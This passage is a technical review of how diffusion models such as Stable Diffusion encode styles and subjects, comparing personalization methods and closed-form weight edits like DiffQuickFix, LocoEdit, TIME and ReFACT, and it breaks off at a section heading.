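In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh" has 68 end tokens after the last subject token, "Gogh", and all of them can carry the painter's name. In causal tracing, restoring "Gogh" late in the encoder would repair one vector and leave those 68 damaged. Yi and colleagues' blanking test shows that this would achieve little, since results were poor without the end tokens even with all the words intact.

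Weight edits can also miss style information carried by the end tokens. Suppose an editor changes a value matrix so that the vector for "Gogh" gives the same output as the vector for "painting". The end tokens pass through the same matrix, but their vectors are different, so the edit may change their outputs only slightly and the style could survive through them. Toker and colleagues give a related warning about methods that assume a subject's information sits in particular tokens. LocoGen's prompt swap avoids this problem because it replaces all 77 vectors in the chosen layers. A style may therefore disappear in the swap but persist after a weight edit to the same layers.

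The token positions that matter depend on the text encoder. In Stable Diffusion 2, an editor has to account for the first end token but can probably ignore the exclamation marks used as padding. DeepFloyd, where Basu and colleagues' weight edits failed, uses T5, which has no causal mask, so information about a painter's name can also spread to the words before it. In Qwen-Image, if Li and colleagues are right, an edit to the text vectors has to take effect in the first block, because after that the image already contains the object.

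Yi and colleagues' method can also be used to check any edit to Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. After removing Van Gogh's style, for example, the editor can encode a prompt with his name, set the word vectors to zero and keep only the end tokens. If the generated image still has his swirls, the edit has not removed the style information carried by the end tokens.

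## What fine-tuning on a new subject shows

Stable Diffusion can draw a generic dog, but it needs further training to draw a particular one. This training, called personalization, teaches a model a specific dog, mug or face from a few photographs, so researchers can use it to study how a model acquires a concept. Methods that change quite different parts of the model have all succeeded. Researchers should therefore be cautious about concluding that a model stores dogs in certain weights because those weights change much more than others, or because training works when only those weights can change.

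### One vector or the whole denoiser

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, changed only a single vector. Their method, Textual Inversion, adds an invented word $S_*$ to the text encoder's lookup table. It trains the word's vector $v$ on three to five photographs of the subject, with captions such as "A photo of $S_*$":

$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(v)) \rVert^2 .$$

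This is the model's ordinary training loss, but the text encoder and the denoiser stay fixed. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the new vector takes up about 3 kilobytes.

Because the denoiser doesn't change, it must already have been able to draw whatever appears in the pictures. This particular mug was almost certainly not in its training data, so the vector selects a combination of shapes, colours and patterns that the denoiser could already produce. By a CLIP-based measure, one vector captured the subject about as well as two or three did, and it left the subject easier to edit. But Gal and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP is not very sensitive to shape and that their method has trouble reproducing precise shapes. One vector can produce a face of the right general kind but not reliably the right person's, and they write that the method doesn't preserve identity well enough to raise concerns about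 convincing fakes.

Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, trained every layer of the denoiser, which in their experience gave the closest likeness to the subject. Their captions had the form "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with little meaning of its own. Training on a few photographs can make the model lose the ability to generate other dogs, so they also trained it on images of ordinary dogs it had generated before fine-tuning.

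In Stable Diffusion, DreamBooth's pictures of 30 subjects had an average similarity of 0.668 to photographs of the same subject, as measured by DINO, a vision network trained without captions. Textual Inversion's pictures scored 0.569, and other real photographs of the subject scored 0.774. People judged DreamBooth's pictures closer to the subject in 68 per cent of comparisons, and Textual Inversion's in 22 per cent.

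Ruiz and colleagues attribute the gap to what the frozen denoiser can express, but the single vector could also be the bottleneck. It has to pass through a frozen text encoder, which may be unable to turn it into the text vectors that would produce the right face. A test would be to keep the denoiser frozen and train more of its input, for example a separate vector for each layer as in P+. If the likeness then matched DreamBooth's, the denoiser must have been able to draw the face before any fine-tuning.

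The gap is larger in newer models. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning Diffusion Transformers via Dynamic Patch Sampling and Block Skipping* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a DINO similarity of 0.338 for Textual Inversion in FLUX, compared with 0.732 for LoRA corrections to the denoiser. In SANA, the figures are 0.419 and 0.737. Textual Inversion also followed prompts poorly in both models, so the vector may simply have been badly trained.

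### Where full fine-tuning changes the weights

Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, looked for a small set of weights that would be enough. They first fine-tuned all of Stable Diffusion's denoiser on pictures of moongates, which are circular openings in garden walls, and measured how much each layer $l$ had changed:

$$\Delta_l = \frac{\lVert \theta'_l - \theta_l \rVert}{\lVert \theta_l \rVert}.$$

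Here $\theta_l$ and $\theta'_l$ are the layer's weights before and after training. The average change was much larger in the cross-attention layers than in the self-attention layers or the rest of the network, although cross-attention has only 5 per cent of the parameters. Other subjects gave similar results.

Their method, Custom Diffusion, therefore trains only the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, plus the vector of a new token $V^*$ when the subject needs one. The trained matrices make up about 3 per cent of the model and take 75 megabytes to store, compared with 3 gigabytes for DreamBooth. The table compares the methods on ten subjects. The first two scores come from CLIP. KID is multiplied by 1,000, and a lower value means that generated pictures of related things stay closer to real ones.

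| What the training changes | Match with the prompt | Similarity to the photographs | KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| one token vector (Textual Inversion) | 0.670 | 0.827 | 22.27 |
| whole denoiser (DreamBooth) | 0.781 | 0.776 | 32.53 |
| whole denoiser and token vector | 0.795 | 0.748 | 19.27 |
| keys, values and token vector (Custom Diffusion) | 0.795 | 0.775 | 20.96 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in which weights training could change. Training 3 per cent of the weights worked about as well as training all of them, and took 6 minutes on two graphics processors instead of 20 minutes on four. Human judges preferred Custom Diffusion's likenesses to those from full fine-tuning in 54 per cent of cases.

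DreamBooth's high KID comes mostly from the generated pictures it uses to preserve the model's other knowledge, not from which weights it trains. Custom Diffusion uses 200 real pictures instead, and when Kumari and colleagues trained it with generated ones, its KID rose to 34.70. Textual Inversion's high similarity score is also misleading, because a picture that copies the photographs scores well even if it leaves out the rest of the prompt.

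The new token vector also contributes substantially to the likeness, so the keys and values don't account for all of it. When the researchers left the vector untrained, similarity to the photographs fell from 0.774 to 0.733, a larger difference than the one between full fine-tuning and Custom Diffusion.

These results show that cross-attention is a good place to add a subject. The measurement of weight change is weaker evidence than it seems. Adam, the usual optimizer for this training, tends to move weights by similar amounts whatever the size of their gradients, so a layer with small initial weights can show a large relative change. The average also includes the query and output matrices, which Custom Diffusion leaves unchanged, and it hides differences between individual cross-attention layers.

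A large change to the weights may not have a large effect either. If training adds $\Delta W$ to a matrix, the layer's output for an input $x$ changes by $\Delta W x$, which can be tiny if the layer's inputs rarely point in the directions that $\Delta W$ mostly acts on. *Dynamic Training-Free Fusion of Subject and Style LoRAs* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier method that measures the importance of LoRA weights by their absolute values, and instead compares the features that the LoRA corrections produce.

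A better clue comes from the way Kumari and colleagues merge two separately trained subjects. For each key or value matrix, they solve

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \lVert W C_{\text{reg}}^{\top} - W_0 C_{\text{reg}}^{\top} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad W C^{\top} = V .$$

$W_0$ is the original matrix, $C$ contains the text vectors for the words in both subjects' captions, and $V$ contains the outputs that the trained matrices give for them. $C_{\text{reg}}$ contains the text vectors of about 1,000 other captions, for which the merged matrix should give the same outputs as $W_0$. The solution takes about two seconds to compute. On five pairs of subjects, the merged model scored 0.800 for matching the prompt and 0.695 for likeness, compared with 0.801 and 0.706 for a model trained on both subjects together.

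The merged matrices keep the trained outputs only for the words in $C$, yet the model can still generate both subjects. Training must therefore have changed the keys and values largely by mapping a few words to new outputs. This fits the idea that cross-attention links names to things the rest of the denoiser can generate.

### Adding a cat by switching weights off

In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) added subjects to Stable Diffusion 1.4 by setting about 1.3 per cent of its attention weights to zero. They called these weights "concept neurons", although each is a single weight rather than an entry in a layer's output. They scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, as CAD does, but used DreamBooth's training loss on photographs of the new subject. A high score therefore marks a weight whose removal should reduce that loss. They added up the scores at several points as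 they shrank the weight, and set it to zero if the total passed a threshold.

On single subjects, Cones scored slightly higher than Custom Diffusion both for matching the prompt (0.361 versus 0.352) and for likeness (0.725 versus 0.722). Cones can also combine subjects by switching off the weights for each one, and with further tuning it can put four subjects into one picture.

The cat appears when these weights are switched off, so the name "concept neurons" is misleading if it suggests that they represent the cat. They are much like the weights that Nguyen and colleagues found were suppressing cassette players and chain saws. The information about the cat is in the choice of which weights to switch off, and that choice is a form of training. Liu and colleagues give every weight a multiplier that starts at 1, run gradient descent on the multipliers, and switch off the weights whose multipliers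 fall far enough.

They also present the weights for different subjects as well separated. In one layer, a cat and a wooden pot shared 2.42 per cent of their combined concept neurons. If this layer has the average density of concept neurons, 1.3 per cent for each subject, that is more than three times the overlap expected by chance, which is about 0.7 per cent.

More than one selection of weights can produce the same subjects. When the researchers searched for the cat and the pot together, the resulting set shared only 53.27 per cent of its weights with the two separate sets combined, yet the model can draw both subjects with either selection. The layer in this example has `attn1` in its module name, which means self-attention in Diffusers, so the search wasn't limited to the layers that receive the text.

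### Sixty-five thousand faces

In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid and colleagues (2024) personalized about 65,000 copies of a model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, each to a different synthetic person. The training changed only the query and value matrices in cross-attention, through rank-1 LoRA updates. This represented each person as a list of about 100,000 numbers, so the researchers could look for patterns across the lists.

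They reduced the lists to their 1,000 main directions of variation. Within that space, they trained linear classifiers to separate people with and without an attribute, such as narrow eyes. Each classifier gives a direction $n$, and an edit moves a person's weights $\theta$ along it:

$$\theta_{\text{edit}} = \theta + \alpha n .$$

The edited model then draws the same person with narrower eyes in every picture. Face-recognition similarity between the pictures before and after this edit was 0.72, compared with 0.53 for Concept Sliders and 0.52 for adding the words to the prompt. Directions for different attributes became less entangled when the researchers used more models to find them.

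A person can be added from a single photograph by training only the coefficients that combine these directions of variation. On 100 new faces, this method scored 0.64 for likeness, compared with 0.43 for ordinary LoRA training on one photograph and 0.69 for LoRA training on several. The restriction helps because the directions already contain what the other models learned about how faces vary.

This is good evidence that identity has a simple linear structure in the trained weights, but not of where the model stores identity. The researchers trained only query and value matrices, which they chose based on earlier work, and left every other weight fixed. Each edit direction also extends across all the chosen matrices, so a direction for narrow eyes doesn't identify a layer for eyes.

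The methods disagree sharply about what has to change:

| Method | What it changes | Stored per subject |
|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | one token vector | about 3 kilobytes |
| Dravid and colleagues | queries and values in cross-attention | about 100,000 numbers |
| Cones | switches off some attention weights | 1.4 megabytes |
| Custom Diffusion | keys and values in cross-attention, one token vector | 75 megabytes |
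| DreamBooth | the whole denoiser | about 3 gigabytes |

All of these methods can add a subject, with varying accuracy. As with B-LoRA's blocks, successfully training a chosen set of weights is weak evidence that the original model stores known subjects there.

### Training only some blocks or steps

Zarei and colleagues instead located a concept before training. To teach PixArt-α a particular dog, they ranked its blocks by how much information about dogs in general each one passes on, then applied DreamBooth to the top 9 of 28. They report that, compared with training all the blocks, this matched pictures to prompts better, preserved the appearance of other breeds such as huskies, and reduced overall image quality less.

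None of these three measures compares the pictures with the photographs of the new dog. A model that had learned very little about the dog could do well on all three, since it would have changed very little. The comparison with full training also can't show that the located blocks are special, because training nine random blocks, or the nine lowest-ranked ones, might preserve huskies equally well. Training those other blocks as a control, and computing a DINO score for the new dog, would test whether the location matters.

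They also used the ranking to remove the styles of 30 artists, training only five blocks for each. They trained the model to respond to a prompt containing the artist's name as it would to the same prompt with "a painting" in place of the name. This removed the styles about as well as training all 28 blocks, with less damage to other concepts. It was also 15 to 20 per cent faster and used about 30 per cent less memory. These savings are modest given how few blocks were trained, probably because each picture must still pass through the whole network.

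Van Gogh's style disappeared from PixArt-α's images only when his name was withheld from about 12 blocks. He is probably among the 30 artists, whom the researchers chose because the model imitates them best. If so, retraining five blocks can suppress a style that other blocks still pass on. Retrained blocks can counteract what the others contribute, whereas swapping the prompt only removes the contribution of the blocks where it is swapped. Successful unlearning in a few blocks therefore doesn't show that only those blocks carried the style.

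In FLUX, Park, Kim and colleagues trained LoRA corrections in all blocks, then stopped the image from attending to the text in 14 consecutive blocks at a time. The subject disappeared only when they did this in the middle blocks, roughly where *SplitFlux* had found the blocks that control content. But this hid the whole prompt from those blocks, including the word "dog", so an ordinary dog might have disappeared as well. Switching off only the LoRA corrections, block by block, would show which of them the new subject depends on.

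They then trained only the middle blocks. Leaving out 30 per cent of the blocks and training at half the resolution lowered the DINO similarity only from 0.732 to 0.719, and leaving out half of the blocks lowered it to 0.696. Hollowed, a method designed for U-Nets that also skips part of the network, scored 0.490 in FLUX when it left out 30 per cent. It scored 0.721 in SANA, so the choice of blocks, or how a method handles the skipped ones, matters much more in some models than in others.

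A layer's LoRA rank limits how much fine-tuning can change it. Shenaj, Errica and Carta (2026), in *Not All Layers Are Created Equal*, learned a separate rank for each layer of Stable Diffusion XL during training. Their corrections took up 0.40 gigabytes and scored about as well as corrections with a uniform rank of 512, which took up 2.8 gigabytes. The best ranks differed between subjects as well as layers, which is evidence against a single location for all subjects. *Diffu-LoRA* (2026) also reports that uneven ranks beat uniform ones, with a better match to the prompt for all six subjects in its comparison.

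Learning a new subject involves more than one range of denoising steps, just as it involves more than one layer. *T-LoRA* (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on separate ranges of noise. Training on the noisiest fifth of the range quickly made the model memorize the poses and backgrounds in the photographs, but those steps were also crucial for the subject's shape and proportions. At the middle steps, the model needed more information about the subject to get fine details right.

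### Separating the name from the look

Nguyen and colleagues' experiments suggest that the model holds known objects more in the feed-forward layers than in cross-attention, since zeroing feed-forward weights erased objects more cleanly. Yet full fine-tuning on a new subject changes cross-attention most. These findings can both be true if the feed-forward layers help to draw things and cross-attention connects them to words, because personalization always has to teach the model a new connection but often needs little new drawing ability.

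A developer could test this by varying the word and the look separately, with the same optimizer and number of steps:

| | Look the model can already draw | Look the model can't draw |
|---|---|---|
| **Word it already knows** | Snoopy as "Snoopy" | a strange new animal as "cat" |
| **New word** | Snoopy as "V*" | a strange new animal as "V*" |

Training on Snoopy under his own name would give a baseline, since the model has almost nothing to learn. If training on him as "V*" produced the same large change in cross-attention as training on an unfamiliar animal, Kumari and colleagues' measurement would mainly show where the model attaches names. If only the animal produced a large change, that change would have more to do with appearance.

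A causal test is still needed to show which weight changes the new subject depends on. After fine-tuning the whole denoiser on a new dog, the developer could restore the original weights in one type of layer at a time and see whether the dog disappears. To find out whether the model handles familiar subjects in the same layers, the developer would also have to run a layer-wise prompt swap on both "V* dog" and "Snoopy" and compare the layers that control each.

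## Editing the weights at the located layers

A developer has to supply photographs to teach a model a particular dog. Removing Van Gogh's style or changing whom the model draws as president takes only text, because the model can already draw a generic painting or the new president's face. The edit only has to make the old words produce that picture instead, and a least-squares formula can calculate the weight change in under a second. Basu and colleagues applied such a formula at the layers they had located, first in the text encoder and later in the U-Net. Other researchers made comparably strong edits without locating anything first, so it is unclear how much locating the layers contributed.

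### The least-squares edit

DiffQuickFix, the 2023 method of Basu and colleagues, changes a single matrix, the output matrix of the first self-attention layer in CLIP's text encoder. Call the original matrix $W'$ and take a pair of captions such as "Van Gogh" and "painting". Let $k$ be the vector that reaches the matrix at the last subject token of the first caption, and $v$ the vector that $W'$ outputs at the last subject token of the second. The new matrix $W$ should turn $k$ into $v$ but otherwise stay close to $W'$. For $N$ pairs, it minimises

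$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W k_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W' \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for changing the matrix. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_i (W k_i - v_i)\,k_i^{\top} + \lambda (W - W') = 0 .$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W$ on one side gives

$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

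The inverse exists for every positive $\lambda$ because the matrices $k_i k_i^{\top}$ have no negative eigenvalues and adding $\lambda I$ raises all the eigenvalues above zero.

A case with two dimensions shows what the formula does. Let $W'$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and let "Van Gogh" be $k = (1, 0)$ and "painting" be $v = (0, 1)$. The new matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} & 0 \\ \frac{1}{1+\lambda} & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

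| Input | Output before | Output at λ = 1 | Output at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Van Gogh" | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.09, 0.91) |
| a neighbour, perhaps "Monet" | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 1.1) | (0.05, 1.35) |
| "painting" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

At $\lambda = 1$ the edit moves "Van Gogh" halfway to "painting", and at $\lambda = 0.1$ it moves it most of the way. It also moves Monet, although nobody asked for that. For a single pair of captions, the output for any input $x$ is

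$$W x = W' x + \frac{k^{\top} x}{\lambda + \lVert k \rVert^2}\,(v - W' k).$$

Every input therefore moves in the same direction, by an amount proportional to its overlap with $k$, the product $k^{\top} x$. The neighbour has an overlap of 0.6, so it moves 60 per cent as far as "Van Gogh", whatever the value of $\lambda$. A smaller $\lambda$ strengthens the edit and its side effects in the same proportion. To remove Van Gogh and spare Monet, an editor has to add something to the formula or find a matrix whose inputs for the two painters overlap less.

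*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) adds a list of concepts to preserve. Its method, UCE, treats each one as another pair whose target is the original output. With the neighbour on that list and $\lambda = 0.1$, "Van Gogh" goes to (0.13, 0.87), while the neighbour goes only to (0.53, 0.87) instead of (0.05, 1.35). But "painting", which the simple edit left unchanged, now moves to (0.56, 0.44), because two dimensions leave no other direction to absorb the change. Text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions, which provide many more directions, but an edit can still shift concepts missing from the list.

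### Editing the first layer of the text encoder

Basu and colleagues applied the formula to each of the encoder's 12 self-attention layers in turn, for styles, objects and facts. Editing the first layer, layer 0, lowered the pictures' CLIP score against the removed concept. When they edited any of layers 1 to 11, the score stayed high and the pictures looked like the unedited model's.

The edited facts were who held each of five offices, from president of the United States to captain of England's Test cricket team. After the edit at layer 0, the score against the outdated answer, such as Donald Trump as president, fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score against the new answer, such as Joe Biden, rose from 0.22 to 0.29. A single update of this matrix also removed 50 artists at once. That many artists fit because their vectors take up only a small part of a 768-dimensional space. To check for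 damage, the researchers removed one concept at a time from a set of ten and tested the other nine, whose scores hardly changed.

DiffQuickFix failed on some prompts that didn't name the edited concept. After an edit to remove Van Gogh's style, the prompt "Starry Night painting" still produced it. After an edit to replace the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the tower. At the first self-attention layer, the vector for "Night" can contain information only from the words up to that point, which don't include Van Gogh's name, so it probably overlaps little with the edited vector. The model must connect the title to the painter later, in the rest of the encoder or in the U-Net, and the edit changes neither. DiffQuickFix therefore redirects the name without removing the style. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts remain in the U-Net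 and that an optimized prompt might still reach them.

The edit may fail at layers 1 to 11 more because of the target than because of the layer. DiffQuickFix makes the edited layer add to the vector for "Gogh" what it would have added for "painting". As with restored activations, a change at layer 0 can spread through the encoder, but a change at layer 5 cannot undo what the earlier blocks have already added.

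If so, tracing and editing both point to layer 0 because it comes first, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that knowledge is stored there. Still, the edit involves no noise, so where the noise enters can't fully explain why layer 0 stands out.

### An encoder edit that works at any depth

ReFACT, the method of Arad and colleagues, edits the second matrix of one MLP in the same encoder. It differs mainly in how it chooses $v$, using gradient descent to find a vector that has the right effect at the end of the encoder rather than copying the layer's output for another caption. For the president, $v$ should make the final vector for "The President of the United States" similar to that for "Joe Biden" and different from those for "Donald Trump" and some unrelated prompts. A closed-form update then writes $v$ into the matrix, discounting directions that are common in ordinary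 text, so it should disturb unrelated words less than the simple formula does. The search makes the method slower, with each edit taking up to two minutes.

Arad and colleagues tried the edit at MLP layers 0 to 10 to choose one for their main experiments. The table gives three scores for some of these layers. Efficacy is the percentage of pictures from the edited prompt that show the new content, and generalization is the same percentage for related prompts. Specificity is the percentage of pictures from unrelated prompts that keep their old content.

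| MLP layer | Default attributes: efficacy | generalization | specificity | Roles and appearances: efficacy | generalization | specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.5 | 68.3 | 88.4 | 100 | 85.8 | 93.5 |
| 1 | 91.0 | 71.8 | 80.7 | 100 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| 5 | 93.0 | 70.8 | 89.2 | 100 | 83.2 | 92.7 |
| 7 | 94.0 | 71.7 | 87.0 | 100 | 97.0 | 94.0 |
| 9 | 94.5 | 77.1 | 86.6 | 100 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
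| 10 | 99.0 | 80.1 | 83.2 | 99.6 | 90.6 | 96.2 |

Efficacy was at least 91 per cent at every layer tested. The choice of layer affected generalization more, but tracing could not have guided that choice because it had classed every MLP layer in the encoder as non-causal. The validation sets had only eight and ten edits, so the ranking of the layers is uncertain, though the broad pattern is much better supported.

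These results suggest that an optimized target, unlike a copied one, can override what other layers contribute. But the two methods also edit different kinds of matrix, which could explain the difference. Running ReFACT's search on the output matrices of self-attention layers 1 to 11 would distinguish between these explanations.

### Editing the located cross-attention layers

In their 2024 paper, Basu and colleagues moved the edit to the U-Net. Their method, LocoEdit, applies the least-squares formula to the key and value matrices of the layers they had located by swapping prompts. Here $k$ is the text vector of the last subject token, and $v$ is the key or value that the original matrix gives for the replacement prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a style edit changes four matrices, which together contain less than 0.5% of the U-Net's weights.

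The edits reduced the CLIP score for style most in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney, and less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL. Factual edits worked about equally well in all four models. In version 1.5, LocoEdit removed styles about as well as DiffQuickFix and two fine-tuning methods. It updated facts better than DiffQuickFix but was slightly worse on objects. The researchers attributed this to LocoEdit changing a character's recognisable features instead of the whole object. On 320 generic prompts, the unedited model scored 30.04 for how well its images matched the prompts. After a style edit, the score was 29.99 with LocoEdit and 29.61 with DiffQuickFix. After an object edit, it was 29.40 with LocoEdit and 29.32 with DiffQuickFix.

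LocoEdit's good result for style in version 1.5 is a little surprising, because the method maps only the last subject token, and the end tokens in that model also carry information about the painter. But the formula moves every vector that overlaps with the one for "Gogh", and the end tokens' vectors may overlap with it a lot. If so, this spillover would help the edit work but also make it less specific.

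There is little evidence that the located layers are better to edit than others. An appendix compares editing them with editing every cross-attention layer. It shows pictures of objects and facts in which editing every layer sometimes gave the wrong result, but it reports no scores. Both edits include the located layers, so the comparison tests how many layers to edit more than which ones. It lacks a control that edits an equal number of layers elsewhere, such as the two at the very start of the U-Net.

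LocoEdit failed on DeepFloyd: the edited model produced incoherent images. Prompt swaps had located layers in DeepFloyd too, so knowing which layers to edit was not enough for a successful edit. Basu and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from the T5 text encoder, which lets information about the painter spread to other tokens. Mapping only the last subject token leaves that information in place, but mapping every token could destroy too much other information.

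Their explanation accounts for at most part of the failure. Leftover information about Van Gogh should produce pictures that still look like Van Goghs, but these pictures made no sense. The edit may also have changed the keys and values of unrelated words, which would happen if T5's vectors overlap strongly. Checking this would require only the text encoder and a list of prompts.

### Editing every cross-attention layer

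Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, edited all 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of searching for the right ones. Their method, TIME, applies the least-squares formula to the layers' keys and values, which takes about 0.4 seconds. They chose these layers because the model combines text and image there, and because the keys and values don't depend on the denoising step or the image.

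To make roses blue by default, TIME maps each token of "a pack of roses" to the same token in "a pack of blue roses" and discards the vector for "blue". This can work because "roses" comes after "blue", so CLIP has mixed the colour into the vector for "roses".

Over 104 such edits, the new attribute appeared in 88.1 per cent of pictures from the edited prompt, up from 10.5 per cent before. It also appeared in 69.0 per cent of pictures from related prompts, so an edit to "a dog" often changed pictures of "a puppy" too. For prompts that the edits should not have affected, 68.3 per cent of pictures kept their old content, down from 90.1 per cent.

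Orgad and colleagues also varied $\lambda$, on eight other edits:

| λ | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.8% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 65.9% | 65.1% |
| 1,000 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| 100,000 | 33.1% | 74.5% |

In the two-dimensional example, where $k$ had a length of 1, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 weakened the edit considerably. Real text vectors must be much longer, because a value of 10 makes so little difference. The table also shows that, as the formula predicts, raising $\lambda$ protects other concepts only by weakening the edit.

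Spillover gets worse when a matrix takes many edits. With 82 edits at once, TIME still had an efficacy of 89 per cent, but its specificity fell to 47 per cent. Some of the spillover affects words with related meanings. When Orgad and colleagues edited the model to draw more software developers as women, it also drew more chief executives as women.

UCE's list of preserved concepts is meant to prevent this. In the comparison with CAD, UCE erased objects with hardly any damage to other classes. After 90 successive edits, ReFACT's scores were only slightly lower than for single edits.

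Arad and colleagues compared ReFACT with TIME on 90 edits to roles and appearances. ReFACT had an efficacy of 93.4 per cent, compared with 52.2 per cent for TIME, and also did better on generalization and specificity. The test puts TIME at a disadvantage because TIME needs the old and new prompts to share words, and many of these pairs, such as "apple" and "avocado", share none. Giving TIME targets more like ReFACT's didn't help, so Arad and colleagues concluded that the difference comes from the component edited. But TIME still had no optimized vector, so they haven't separated the effect of the component from that of the target.

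ReFACT, which edits the text encoder, did worse on faces than TIME, which edits cross-attention. When ReFACT was used to add glasses to a celebrity, it could turn the face into someone else's. TIME didn't have this problem, and moving ReFACT's edit to another encoder layer helped little or not at all. The choice between the text encoder and cross-attention may therefore matter more for an edit's side effects than for whether it works.

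### Does location predict edit success?

The five methods differ both in where they edit and in how they choose the target:

| Method | What it edits | How its developers chose the site | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffQuickFix | output matrix of the encoder's first self-attention layer | causal tracing | the layer's output for another caption |
| LocoEdit | keys and values in a few neighbouring layers | prompt swaps | keys and values for another prompt |
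| TIME | keys and values in all 16 cross-attention layers | text meets image there | keys and values for a more specific prompt |
| UCE | keys and values in cross-attention | generalizes TIME | as in TIME, plus preserved concepts |
| ReFACT | second matrix of one encoder MLP | scores on a validation set | an optimized vector |

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues directly tested whether the location of a concept in a language model predicts where an edit will succeed. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J recalls correctly through the model's layers, then edited each fact at nine layers with ROME, the closed-form method that ReFACT adapts. If tracing finds the right place to edit, edits should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effect for that fact.

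Tracing effects did not meaningfully predict edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, success was slightly lower for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13).

A ceiling effect explains part of this null result. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, so there was little variance for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. Much of the variance remained, yet tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do, so an edit at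 one layer can override what others contribute. ReFACT's success at 11 different layers looks like the same phenomenon in an image model.

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for image models, although it would take little compute. For 30 painters, a researcher could swap the prompt in each of Stable Diffusion 1.5's 15 pairs of neighbouring layers, then apply LocoEdit to the same pair and compare how much of the style each intervention removes. Ten pictures for each swap and each edit would make 9,000 pictures, which would take two and a half hours to generate at one per second. The comparison would show whether the swap predicts the edit's success for a particular painter better than the layer numbers alone.

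The link should be closer for prompt swaps than for causal tracing, because the swap and the edit are nearly the same intervention. A perfect edit gives the layer the same key and value at "Gogh" as it would have received for "painting", and the swap does the same at that position. Prompt swaps are therefore a sensible guide for LocoEdit, but LocoEdit's success adds little independent evidence that the swaps found the right layers.

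Orgad and colleagues found that TIME's success correlated at 0.73 with how well the unedited model drew the new content when explicitly prompted for it. For an edit that makes roses blue, it therefore makes sense to check whether the model can draw "blue roses" before considering which layers to edit.

DiffQuickFix's result at layer 0 is the best evidence among the closed-form edits that location matters, since Basu and colleagues applied the same method to 12 layers and only one worked. ReFACT's results at other depths limit that conclusion to one kind of edit. TIME and UCE show that an editor can succeed without first locating the right layers, but they don't show that all layers are equally good to edit. TIME edits 16 layers, including the two that control style, and those two could account for all of its effect on style. Applying TIME to only the other 14 would settle this. If that still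 removed Van Gogh's brushwork, there would be no particular reason to edit the located layers. If the brushwork remained, TIME would be changing many matrices unnecessarily, at least when the aim is to remove a style.

### Location-guided edits since 2025

Yamamoto and colleagues' 2026 experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5 compared training the located components with training random ones, a control that LocoEdit lacks. Training the located components worked far better, which is the clearest evidence so far that locating components can help with editing an image model. However, the experiment used gradient training, and the same language-model reader supplied both the ranking of the components and the training signal, so a closed-form edit might not benefit as much.

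Zarei and colleagues (2025) removed artists from PixArt-α by training the five located blocks, but they did not compare this with training five other blocks. As with LocoEdit, the benefit could come from changing less of the model.

*Empty SPACE* (2026) instead chooses the weights during the edit itself. It builds on UCE but iteratively solves for sparse key and value matrices. It selects weights that are useful for the edit, which aren't necessarily the ones that carried the concept before.

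Developers have combined closed-form updates with training to make many edits. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), MACE can remove up to 100 concepts this way, and EMCID can make more than 1,000 changes at once.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses LocoEdit and UCE as baselines because they need no retraining, and calls them "architecture-agnostic". That label is too broad, because the closed-form edit relies on each word having one text vector that stays the same at every denoising step. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, where text and image vectors mix, "Gogh" reaches a later block as a different vector at each step and in each picture. An editor could average over many of these vectors, but that makes the edit less exact. Editing only the first block, where the text hasn't yet mixed with the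 image, would avoid the problem, but that block may not be the one that controls the style.

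## Measuring what an edit changes and what it spares

Suppose an editor has removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion, and "a house in the style of Van Gogh" now produces an ordinary painted house. Other descriptions of his work may still bring the style back, and the edit may have damaged the model's rendering of Monet's style. Orgad and colleagues measure these effects with three scores adopted from research on language models: efficacy for the edited prompt, generalization for other prompts that imply the concept, and specificity for unrelated prompts. The results depend heavily on the test. UCE, the closed-form edit with a list of concepts to preserve, is among the least damaging methods on one benchmark and among the most damaging on another.

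### Testing the removal of one style

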